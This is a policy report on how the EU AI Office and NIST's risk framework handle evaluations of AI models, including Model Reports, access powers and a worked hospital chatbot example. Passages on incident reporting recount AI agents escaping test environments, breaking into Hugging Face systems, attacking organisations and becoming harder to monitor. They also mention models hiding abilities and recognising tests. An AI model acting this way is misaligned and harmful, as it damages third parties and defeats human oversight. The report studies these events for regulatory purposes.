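Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By August 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that Meta had declined to sign the Code and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that refuse to sign must still evaluate and document their models. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that the Commission also uses the Code when it assesses the methods of companies that have not signed.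 Meta could therefore have to provide much of the same evidence as signatories, in its own format.

### What companies tell the public

Companies do not have to publish their Model Reports, so outsiders have to rely on frameworks and system cards. The table compares the Code's main reporting items with company practice as described publicly in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's Transparency Hub. The OpenAI document is also the public summary of the company's safety framework under the Code.

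| Code item | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Promises details in system cards or other reports at launch | Publishes safety test and red-teaming results in system cards |
| Tests and scoring | Uses proxy tests with pre-set performance levels, but gives neither the tests nor the levels | Leaves the details to each system card |
| Elicitation | Treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability | Not described |
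| Human baselines | Defines some risk tiers by comparison with novices or experts | Not described |
| Random samples | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| External evaluators | "May" seek outside input | Names AISI, CAISI and METR as past evaluators |
| Regular updates | Decides every six months whether to update the Model Report | Publishes Risk Reports every three to six months |

The gaps in the table don't show that either company has broken its commitments, because neither document reports on a particular model and the Code requires most of these details only in the confidential report. System cards fill some of the gaps. For example, Anthropic published an estimated human baseline and a comparison with an earlier model for the biological trial of Claude Mythos 5.2.

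The choice of baseline matters. For example, OpenAI places a model in its second tier for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021. This baseline predates today's chatbots, so a new model can't appear harmless just because older models already give the same help.

OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's in two places. The Code requires an updated report every six months unless an exception applies, while OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update. OpenAI also considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code allows this exception only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed at all, so a model that gained internet access but no new skills would not qualify for it. OpenAI also promises an update if new uses or integrations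 materially increase the risk, which would cover some cases like this.

Harmful manipulation is a larger gap. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four mandatory risks, but OpenAI's public framework has them only for the other three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may be better than testing before it. The full framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain more.

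METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that shows what a framework built around the Code could look like, with sections on the contents of Model Reports, updates and record keeping. The August 2025 version includes a human baseline in its example of a cyber tier. A model reaches that tier if it can succeed half the time on challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. A company that adopted this tier would have to report how long experts took.

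In the November 2025 version of the template, METR wrote that it did not believe the template was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels, so a company could copy the headings and still fall short of the Code.

### Whether the Code changed reporting

Companies tested models and published the results before the Code existed. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework the same year. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) matches passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies to the safety measures in a draft of the Code. The paper does not assess whether the companies complied, but it shows that the Code's drafters could draw on existing practice.

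The companies say the Code confirms what they were already doing. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI wrote that signing "reinforces" measures it had pioneered. Anthropic said the Code advanced values it had long championed. A year later, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) again stressed that the company had published system cards "for years". These statements are weak evidence, because a company looks better if it appears to have led the regulator.

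The dates of framework revisions don't settle the question either. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the Code's measures with the policies of eight developers and listed frameworks for five of them. OpenAI and Anthropic had revised theirs in April and May 2025, before the final Code appeared on 10 July. Those revisions could still have been responses to drafts of the Code, since METR had already based a version of its template on the third draft. The other three frameworks are dated after the final Code, Meta's on 14 July, xAI's on 20 August and Google DeepMind's on 22 September, but Meta did not sign the Code.

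California law is another possible explanation for the later changes. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework less than two weeks earlier, on 19 December 2025, and describes it as its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, about nine weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and gave both SB 53 and the Code as reasons. METR's template started with the Code in August 2025 and added SB 53 in November.

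The wording of the new frameworks is better evidence of the laws' influence than their dates. Both laws clearly influenced OpenAI's framework. Its definition of cyber risk repeats the Code's almost word for word. Its definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, a list that comes from the California law.

The Code's influence is clearest in companies' coverage of harmful manipulation, because the California law does not list manipulation as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but manipulation is one of the four risks in its 2026 framework. Anthropic covers manipulation in its compliance framework but not in the thresholds of its voluntary policy. The most likely explanation is that both companies added it because the Code requires signatories to assess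 it.

However, OpenAI added the category to its public framework without a measurable tier or a pre-release test. In OpenAI's case, the Code changed what the company reports on more clearly than how it tests. The confidential Model Reports could show a larger effect, because the Code created a duty to give a regulator full results and random transcripts. But outsiders can't compare those reports with what companies recorded before.

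### Why the fullest evidence stays secret

Companies have strong reasons to keep parts of a Model Report secret. A transcript from the hacking test could contain a working attack on software that hospitals still use. A description of how the testers drew out the model's abilities could help criminals do the same. The report must also describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and any training techniques that change the risks, which rivals would like to know. If companies had to publish everything, they would probably write less. Article 78 of the Act therefore obliges the authorities to keep the information confidential and secure. Security matters because a thief who broke into the AI Office's files could find the secrets of several frontier developers at once.

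Secrecy prevents independent researchers from checking the company's reasoning and customers from comparing models. Martino Lena, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), argues that safety claims depend on choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She objects that providers don't have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating what companies choose.

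Signatories must explain their decision to proceed in the Model Report, and under Measure 10.1 they must keep track of their key decisions and be able to show them on request. Her objection is therefore too strong when applied to the AI Office, but she is right about the public, which may get only a high-level summary.

A common format would also help the AI Office. GovAI found that biological risk evaluations are difficult to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If one company reports that its fine-tuned model solved 38 per cent of its hacking tasks, and another reports that its model solved 25 per cent of a different set in a plain chat window, the AI Office might not be able to tell from the reports which model is more dangerous.

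Much of the useful information about an evaluation would give attackers little help. A company could usually publish a summary with the number of tasks, the score and its margin of error, the type of elicitation, the human baseline and the threshold it set in advance, while withholding the tasks and transcripts. It would also need to withhold results that point to a weakness in a particular safeguard. Readers would still have to trust that the company had not left out a worse result, but the AI Office has the full report and could check the summary against it. If the Office published the outcome of that check, the public could rely on the summary without seeing the withheld material.

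## How the EU AI Office checks evaluations and runs its own

The company that tests a model also writes the Model Report, so the AI Office needs a way to check the results. Since 2 August 2026, it has had legal powers to demand information, test models itself and punish breaches.

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" between the AI Office and providers "a first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its powers if these dialogues are not sufficient.

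### From a request to a fine

Suppose the AI Office doubts the invented company's claim that its new model solved only 38 per cent of a set of hard hacking tasks. Under Article 91, the Commission can request information, such as the logs of every run. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

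The next step is to test the model, and the European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for doing so. The Office may evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, even if that information is sufficient. A warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office, can prompt such an investigation. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before asking for access, the Office may also choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

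Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

As a last resort, the Commission can impose a fine under Article 101. The maximum for a large company is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that refusing an information request is itself a punishable breach. The maximum fine is the same as for the breach the information might reveal, so a company can't count on a smaller fine if it hides a bad result.

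### What access the Commission can demand

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. To get access to a model, the Commission adopts a decision specifying the technical means, the components it wants to access and the time limit. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The table shows what the Commission can ask for and how each kind of access could improve a test.

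| Access | Possible use in a test |
|---|---|
| API (a connection through which software sends requests to the model) | Run many tasks automatically |
| Model weights | Fine-tune the model to draw out abilities that it hides or refuses to use |
| Source code | Find filters or added instructions that change the score |
| Hosting infrastructure | Confirm that the tested version is the one customers get |
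| System state during a run | Examine the model's internal activity, or suppress signs that it recognises the test |
| Everything the provider's employees can reach | Use helpful-only versions and internal tools, so that elicitation is as good as the company's |

API access alone would often not be enough, because testers who can only send prompts may not get past refusals that hide what the model can do. They also have to trust that the company has connected them to the right version, since a company that recognised the Office's account could send its requests to a safer model.

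The decision can also set a minimum speed and capacity, which affect how long an evaluation takes. Suppose the Office wants ten attempts at each of the company's 250 hacking tasks, with a limit of eight hours per attempt, for a total of up to 20,000 hours of running time. The test could last 83 days if the company allowed only ten runs at once, but about four days if it allowed 200. Under Article 2 of the regulation, providers must make sure that technical or other constraints do not "materially impede" the evaluation.

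The Commission may also tell the company to switch off any logging of what the testers do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. If the company could read the test prompts, it could train its next model on them or adjust its filters to block them. A later test with the same prompts would then make the model look safer than it is.

Developers also use logs to notice when an AI agent tries to leave its test environment, so with the logs switched off, the Commission would need to do its own live monitoring during a dangerous test.

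Access to the weights involves a similar trade-off. Testers could use the weights on the company's computers, which avoids making a second copy that someone could steal. But the company would then control the machines the Commission uses to check the company's claims.

The Commission can do the testing with its own staff or appoint outside experts, who must meet independence requirements. It can recruit them through an open call, choose them from a standing list, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or hire them through public procurement.

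### The company's rights

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline.

The company can also ask to see the Commission's file, but only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts working for the company can normally see unredacted documents if they agree to keep them confidential.

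If the Commission had switched off the company's logs, the company would have no record of the test, and its technical experts could be essential for checking whether a task was broken or the grader made mistakes. The right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents, and the implementing regulation does not specify whether these include raw test transcripts. If the Commission withheld the transcripts, the experts could not properly check the score.

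The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. A request for information or access, or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. Even when the Commission acts late in the period, the evaluation records that the Code requires signatories to keep should usually still exist.

### Stopping a model before a full investigation

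An investigation could take months, and a company may launch a model on the day it delivers the Model Report. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it makes a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before a full investigation.

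A high score on a hacking test would not by itself show that a company had violated the Act, because the Act doesn't prohibit dangerous capabilities. The Commission would have an easier case against a company that had skipped the test than against one that had tested its model properly and reported the danger honestly. To act against the company that had tested, the Commission would have to argue that its safeguards were too weak to meet the duty to reduce systemic risks.

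### The first requests

The AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor the use of released models. The question about access matters for evaluations because the Office can't judge how far to trust an outside test without knowing what the testers had access to.

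Not every provider received these questions, because the Office was already in close contact with some of them. Not receiving them therefore does not mean that the Office was satisfied with a company's tests.

The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, whose work includes model testing and evaluation. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission also lists three channels for reporting suspected breaches:

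- **Whistleblower tool:** people who work with a provider can report it securely.
- **Downstream channel:** companies that build on a general-purpose model can report the model's provider.
- **Complaint tool:** anyone can complain about an AI system that the AI Office supervises.

A whistleblower may be the only person who can tell the Office that a company ran a test five times and reported only the best result. The whistleblower tool is the only channel that accepts anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Since 2 August, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* notes that they should hear about follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

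The complaint tool is less useful for checking model evaluations because a complaint must concern an AI system, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, explains in its guidance. A researcher who doubted a model's published scores would have to complain about a product built on the model, such as a chatbot.

### What the Office learned about the Hugging Face incident

During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models left the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Pană (2026) covered the incident for Forbes Romania on 22 July in *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne*, 11 days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

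The EU learned of the break-in from OpenAI, but accounts differ on how. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI also notified the AI Office. But the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

The Office can't rely on companies to report every incident. In September, independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report. OpenAI also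 had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

That does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. Providers must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported but that future incidents may not have to be.

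Anthropic had a similar incident, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had sent questions to both companies by 9 October. The Office had found the documents that the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

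The questions cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment and security. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore not yet used Article 92 to test either company's models over these incidents.

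Any fine would be legally difficult to impose, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases.

The exemption is less of an obstacle to an evaluation. If the models involved, or closely related ones, are on sale in the EU, the Office can test the released versions to investigate systemic risk without first showing that anyone broke the law. Such a test could show whether those versions also try to leave a test environment, which the companies' answers to written questions cannot establish.

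### Whether the Office has enough people

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a Commission official who gave a slightly higher figure of 38 for the AI safety team, along with 34 for the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 people in the whole Office. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

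By a rough calculation, the unit's 36 people could fully evaluate about 16 models a year. This assumes that testing a model for each of the Code's four mandatory risks takes three people 20 business days, so a full evaluation takes 240 person-days. It also assumes that each employee works 220 days a year and spends half of them on testing. If ten companies each released three advanced models a year, the unit could fully test about half of them.

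These assumptions are optimistic because good biologists and security testers are hard to hire, and the same people may also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and prepare cases that will stand up in court. Outside experts could help, especially with specialised tests, but Office staff would still have to design and check the work.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter oversight, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and that its first three to six months would "set the tone for years". In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them, including evaluation results.

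The argument for dialogue is that it uses little staff time and can improve a company's tests before release, while a formal case may continue after the model is obsolete. But a cooperative company can still be wrong about its model, and more dialogue would not necessarily reveal the mistake.

The Office could check more companies by repeating only part of each one's tests. For example, it could rerun 50 of the invented company's 250 hacking tasks, chosen at random, with its own elicitation. Suppose the model solved 19 of them in the company's test and 28 in the Office's. It solved 16 tasks in both tests, another 12 only in the Office's, and another three only in the company's. If the two tests were equally good at drawing out the model's ability, a split at least as uneven as 12 to three would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. The Office would have good reason to suspect that the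 company's elicitation was too weak and to demand a full retest.

With an eight-hour limit, the 50 runs would take at most 400 hours in total, compared with 20,000 for the full test. If companies knew that the Office might repeat any of their tests, they would also have a stronger reason to do them well the first time.

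## What the NIST framework asks evaluators to measure and record

Because the AI RMF is voluntary, it affects evaluations only where an organisation finds it useful or somebody else requires it.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the framework's four functions into numbered subcategories, each describing a result to achieve. Organisations may adopt some or all of them. The Playbook, an online companion, suggests actions for each subcategory. Its evaluation page is NIST's *Measure*.

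Suppose a hospital plans to use a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions about operations and medicines, based on its own leaflets. The hospital and its figures are invented.

### Setting the context of use

The hospital starts with the Map function. Under Map 1.1, it records what the chatbot is for, who will use it, in what setting, and what good or harm it could do. The users will include people with limited English, relatives asking on a patient's behalf, and worried patients typing on a phone at night. A test that used only neatly worded questions from staff would miss most of this variety.

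Under Map 2.2, the hospital documents the chatbot's knowledge limits and how people will oversee its answers. The leaflets cover common medicines but not unusual combinations, so the chatbot should pass questions about those to a nurse.

The hospital then estimates how likely and how serious each harm is (Map 5.1) and decides how much risk it will tolerate (Map 1.5). It worries most that the chatbot will tell a patient to keep taking a blood thinner before an operation when the hospital's instructions are to stop. The patient could then bleed dangerously. Because a nurse also phones every patient before surgery, the hospital decides to tolerate wrong answers to at most 1 per cent of questions about medicines.

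By this point, the hospital should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. It might conclude that a search box for its leaflets would meet most of the need with less risk.

### Choosing measures and testers

Under Measure 1.1, the hospital chooses metrics for its most significant risks first. It picks two for the blood-thinner risk. The first is the share of answers about medicines that contradict the hospital's instructions. The second is how often the chatbot passes a question to a nurse when the leaflets don't cover it.

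The hospital also documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. For example, it has no practical way to find out how many patients put off calling a doctor after reading a reassuring answer. A reader who didn't know this could take two good scores as proof that the chatbot was safe. NIST also suggests listing the metrics the organisation considered but did not use, which makes it harder to quietly drop one because it gave a bad result.

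Measure 1.3 calls for assessors who were not front-line developers of the system. They can be internal experts, independent outsiders or both, so the hospital can use its own pharmacists if they did not build the chatbot. The Playbook suggests checking whether testers have enough independence, enough resources and an incentive to find problems. Pharmacists who report to the manager in charge of launching the chatbot might hesitate to fail it.

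### Testing in conditions like real use

The pharmacists write 1,000 questions about medicines. The chatbot answers two of them wrongly, or 0.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.02 to 0.7 per cent. This is within the hospital's limit.

But under Measure 2.3, an organisation should demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment, and patients are more likely than pharmacists to misspell drug names, use brand names and leave out details. The hospital therefore runs a test with 400 questions from callers to its telephone advice line and finds eight wrong answers, or 2 per cent. The interval is wide, from about 0.9 to 3.9 per cent, but the best estimate is twice the limit. Five of the eight questions used brand names that do not appear in the leaflets. The hospital adds these names and tests again with 1,000 new questions from callers.

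Measure 2.2 applies because the test uses questions from real people. The callers should be representative of the chatbot's users, and NIST suggests that organisations get informed consent from anyone whose data they use for testing.

Measure 2.1 covers the documentation of test sets, metrics and tools. The hospital's record of its final tests might look like this:

| | Wrong answers about medicines | Referrals to a nurse |
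|---|---|---|
| Test set | 1,000 questions from callers | 200 questions that the leaflets do not answer |
| Assessors | Two pharmacists who did not build the chatbot | Two nurses who did not build the chatbot |
| Limit set in advance | At most 1 per cent | At least 85 per cent |
| Result | 3 wrong, or 0.3 per cent (95 per cent interval: 0.1 to 0.9) | 184 referred, or 92 per cent (87 to 95) |
| Difference from real use | Callers spoke to a person and may type differently | Staff wrote the questions |
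| Not measured | Whether patients follow the advice | Whether patients then contact the nurse |

### The characteristics of trustworthy AI

Measures 2.5 to 2.11 correspond to the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI listed in NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact, which is not on that list.

| Measure | Subject | What the hospital could test |
|---|---|---|
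| 2.5 | Valid and reliable | Whether the chatbot gives the same advice when patients word a question differently |
| 2.6 | Safe | Whether it refers patients to a nurse when it reaches the limits of its knowledge |
| 2.7 | Secure and resilient | Whether a user can make it ignore its instructions |
| 2.8 | Accountable and transparent | Whether staff can trace a wrong answer to a particular leaflet |
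| 2.9 | Explainable and interpretable | Whether patients understand where an answer came from |
| 2.10 | Privacy-enhanced | Whether it reveals anything about other patients |
| 2.11 | Fair, with harmful biases managed | Whether people with limited English get more wrong answers |
| 2.12 | Environmental impact | How much electricity it uses per answer |

Subcategories 2.5 and 2.6 are stricter than 2.11. Under 2.5 and 2.6, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is valid, reliable and safe, and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. Under 2.11, it need only evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. If the chatbot gave three times as many wrong answers to people with limited English, the hospital could satisfy the wording of 2.11 by recording that. Deciding what to do about it belongs to the Manage function. The Playbook also suggests defining acceptable differences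 between groups and what to do if the system exceeds them.

The Playbook also warns that a system can be unfair even if its results are balanced across groups. For example, a chatbot could be equally accurate for every group but unusable for a blind patient because it does not work with a screen reader.

Under Measure 2.13, the organisation evaluates the metrics themselves, because people can oversimplify or game them. A chatbot that passed every question to a nurse would score perfectly on both of the hospital's metrics without helping anyone. The hospital should therefore add a third metric for how often the chatbot answers questions that the leaflets cover.

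### What the Generative AI Profile added

The AI RMF predates most companies' use of chatbots, and in July 2024 NIST published a supplement for generative AI, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). The profile (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, 2024) describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The hospital's main worry falls under "confabulation", the confident presentation of false content. NIST's example is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

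The profile gives red-teaming a larger role. It recommends regular adversarial testing to find vulnerabilities and possible misuse, and treats red-teaming as one way to gather structured feedback from the public. NIST also recommends red-teaming to check whether a system reveals samples of its training data, according to myctrl.tools' *Measure 2*, a third-party copy of some of the profile's suggested actions.

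The hospital could invite nurses and former patients to spend an afternoon trying to get dangerous advice from the chatbot. If they found six ways, the hospital would know what to fix, but not how often ordinary patients would run into the same problems. It would still need the test on callers' questions to estimate that.

NIST tells organisations to plan for the risk of relying too much on benchmark numbers without understanding their limits in a particular setting. It suggests checking that benchmark data represent the system's users, and keeping tests of human proficiency separate from tests of what the AI can do. For example, a high score on a medical licensing exam would be weak evidence that the chatbot can apply the hospital's leaflets, because examiners design the exam for people and assume that anyone who passes can also read a leaflet.

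Parts of the profile are now out of date. NIST limited it to risks that had empirical evidence in 2024, and reported that language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. By 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's tier for help with known chemical and biological weapons. A frontier developer therefore needs newer evidence than the profile offers, but the hospital can still use most of its advice.

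### Monitoring after launch

Under Measure 2.4, the hospital monitors the chatbot in use and compares its performance with the test results. Suppose pharmacists review 500 random answers about medicines each month and investigate if they find five or more wrong ones. If the error rate stays at 0.3 per cent, they will have a false alarm in about 2 per cent of months. If it rises to 2 per cent, they have a 97 per cent chance of noticing the increase in the first month. If it rises only to 1 per cent, the chance is 56 per cent, so they could easily miss the increase for a month or two.

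Measure 3 covers tracking risks over time, including risks that are hard to measure. Patients should be able to report problems and appeal outcomes, and the organisation should build this feedback into its metrics. NIST also suggests comparing the system with simpler alternatives and with human performance. If nurses on the advice line gave wrong answers 1 per cent of the time, a chatbot's error rate of 0.3 per cent would look much better than it does without that comparison.

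Under Measure 4, the organisation asks experts and users whether it is measuring the right things. For example, nurses might report that patients keep eating breakfast before surgery. The hospital's tests covered only medicines, so it would need to add questions about fasting.

NIST published this advice on monitoring in 2023. Three years later, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, described how hard it is to follow. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced AI. It divides monitoring into six categories:

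- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended
- **Operations:** whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service
- **Human factors:** how people interact with it, and whether it is transparent and useful to them
- **Security:** whether it is vulnerable to attack or misuse
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and policies
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether it benefits people more widely

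Rao and colleagues found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary, but they also found that trusted guidelines and standards for it are lacking. The hospital would face several of the difficulties they list. Correct answers to check the chatbot against are often late, expensive or unavailable. If pharmacists need two minutes to check each answer, reviewing 500 answers a month takes them about 17 hours. Pop-up surveys are cheaper, but one workshop participant warned that most people ignore them and only unhappy users reply. Detailed logs would help the hospital trace errors, but would also contain patients' health information. If the hospital bought the underlying model from another company, it might struggle to keep up with the supplier's updates.

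Workshop participants focused more on human factors than the research papers did, which Rao and colleagues think could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. That is plausible, but the counts measure what participants chose to talk about, not how often each kind of failure occurs. The report mostly catalogues problems, so a hospital looking for a monitoring method would find a useful list of things to plan for but no recommended sample size or schedule.

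### What the ordered revision could change

In July 2025, the White House ordered NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. This could have a small or a large effect on evaluations, depending on how NIST interprets the order. A March presentation by NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work.

Deleting only the banned terms would leave Measure almost intact. Measure 2.11 refers to "fairness and bias" and 2.12 to "environmental impact and sustainability", so neither would change. The diversity wording is mainly in Govern 3, on the workforce, and Map 1.2, on the people who establish the context of use. Without it, an organisation might be less likely to involve people who would notice, for example, that many of the hospital's patients do not read English well.

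The Playbook, which NIST plans to update after the framework, contains more material that the order could affect. It suggests estimating greenhouse gas emissions under 2.12 and discusses "equality and equity" under 2.11. The Generative AI Profile also covers misinformation, as part of its "information integrity" risk, but the order names only the AI RMF.

On a broad reading of the order, NIST could drop 2.12 as climate policy and cut the advice to compare results between demographic groups. Cutting that advice would harm evaluations more than dropping 2.12. Even when the average error rate is 0.3 per cent, the rate among people with limited English can be much higher, and a wrong answer about a blood thinner is dangerous regardless of one's view of diversity programmes. A hospital could still compare groups without NIST's advice, but a busy one might not think to do so.

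### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

Bloomberg Law's *New AI Risk Guardrails for Companies Emerging With Texas Law* (2026) reports that Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, rewards companies for following NIST's guidance but doesn't require them to. The bill behind the act, Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, covers anyone whose product or service Texas residents use, including companies in other states.

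The Texas act bans only a few harms, and most of them only when they are intentional, such as developing AI to encourage suicide. But it also gives the state more power to investigate, according to *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025).

The defence is in Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter of state law that the act created. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, such as through testing (including red-teaming). An internal review also counts, but only if the company "substantially complies" with the latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework.

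Under the wording of the law, this clause protects a company only if it discovers its violation, so following NIST's framework is not enough. A company that finds the violation by red-teaming is protected whether or not it follows NIST's guidance. Some summaries make the defence sound broader. *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State-Level AI Governance* (2025), by the US law firm Morgan Lewis, lists substantial compliance with the framework as a safe harbour in its own right.

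The defence would help a Texas hospital only in limited circumstances. A chatbot that gave wrong advice about blood thinners by mistake would probably not violate the act, and the defence does not apply to a patient's negligence claim. But the act requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in connection with treatment. If the hospital forgot to do this and an internal review found the omission, records based on NIST's guidance could help it claim the defence. The hospital would also have 60 days after a notice from the attorney general to correct the problem, and the penalty would be $10,000 to $12,000 if it could have corrected the violation but didn't.

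The records could help the hospital even if it never needed the defence. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations and a description of its monitoring, all of which a hospital that had followed the Measure function would already have.

It is unclear what "substantially complies" means for guidance that lets organisations choose which parts to follow. A court might or might not find that a hospital complied if it used half the subcategories and explained why it skipped the rest. The reference to the latest version adds to the uncertainty, because NIST could change the conditions for the Texas defence by rewriting the profile, without a vote in Texas.

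Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, set a stricter test. A company had to find and fix its violation and also comply with the AI RMF or a comparable framework. Colorado has since amended the law, so these requirements may have changed. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards, which could include NIST's guidance.

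Buyers can also make the guidance binding through contracts. NIST suggests that contracts with AI suppliers specify quality standards and let the buyer evaluate the supplier's processes. The hospital could require its chatbot supplier to provide test results under Measures 2.5 to 2.11 and give a month's notice before changing the model. If the supplier did not, the hospital could sue for breach of contract. A small clinic would have less power to negotiate such terms with a large developer.

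The federal government is the biggest buyer. Rao and colleagues note that White House memorandum M-25-21 requires continuous monitoring at federal agencies, which gives the agencies a reason to demand monitoring data from their suppliers.

### Whether flexible guidance is enough

A hospital could do all of this and still harm patients. The AI RMF's core describes how organisations should benefit from the framework but cites no evidence that those who follow it cause less harm. Critics can reasonably ask for such evidence, especially when a state offers legal protection to organisations that comply.

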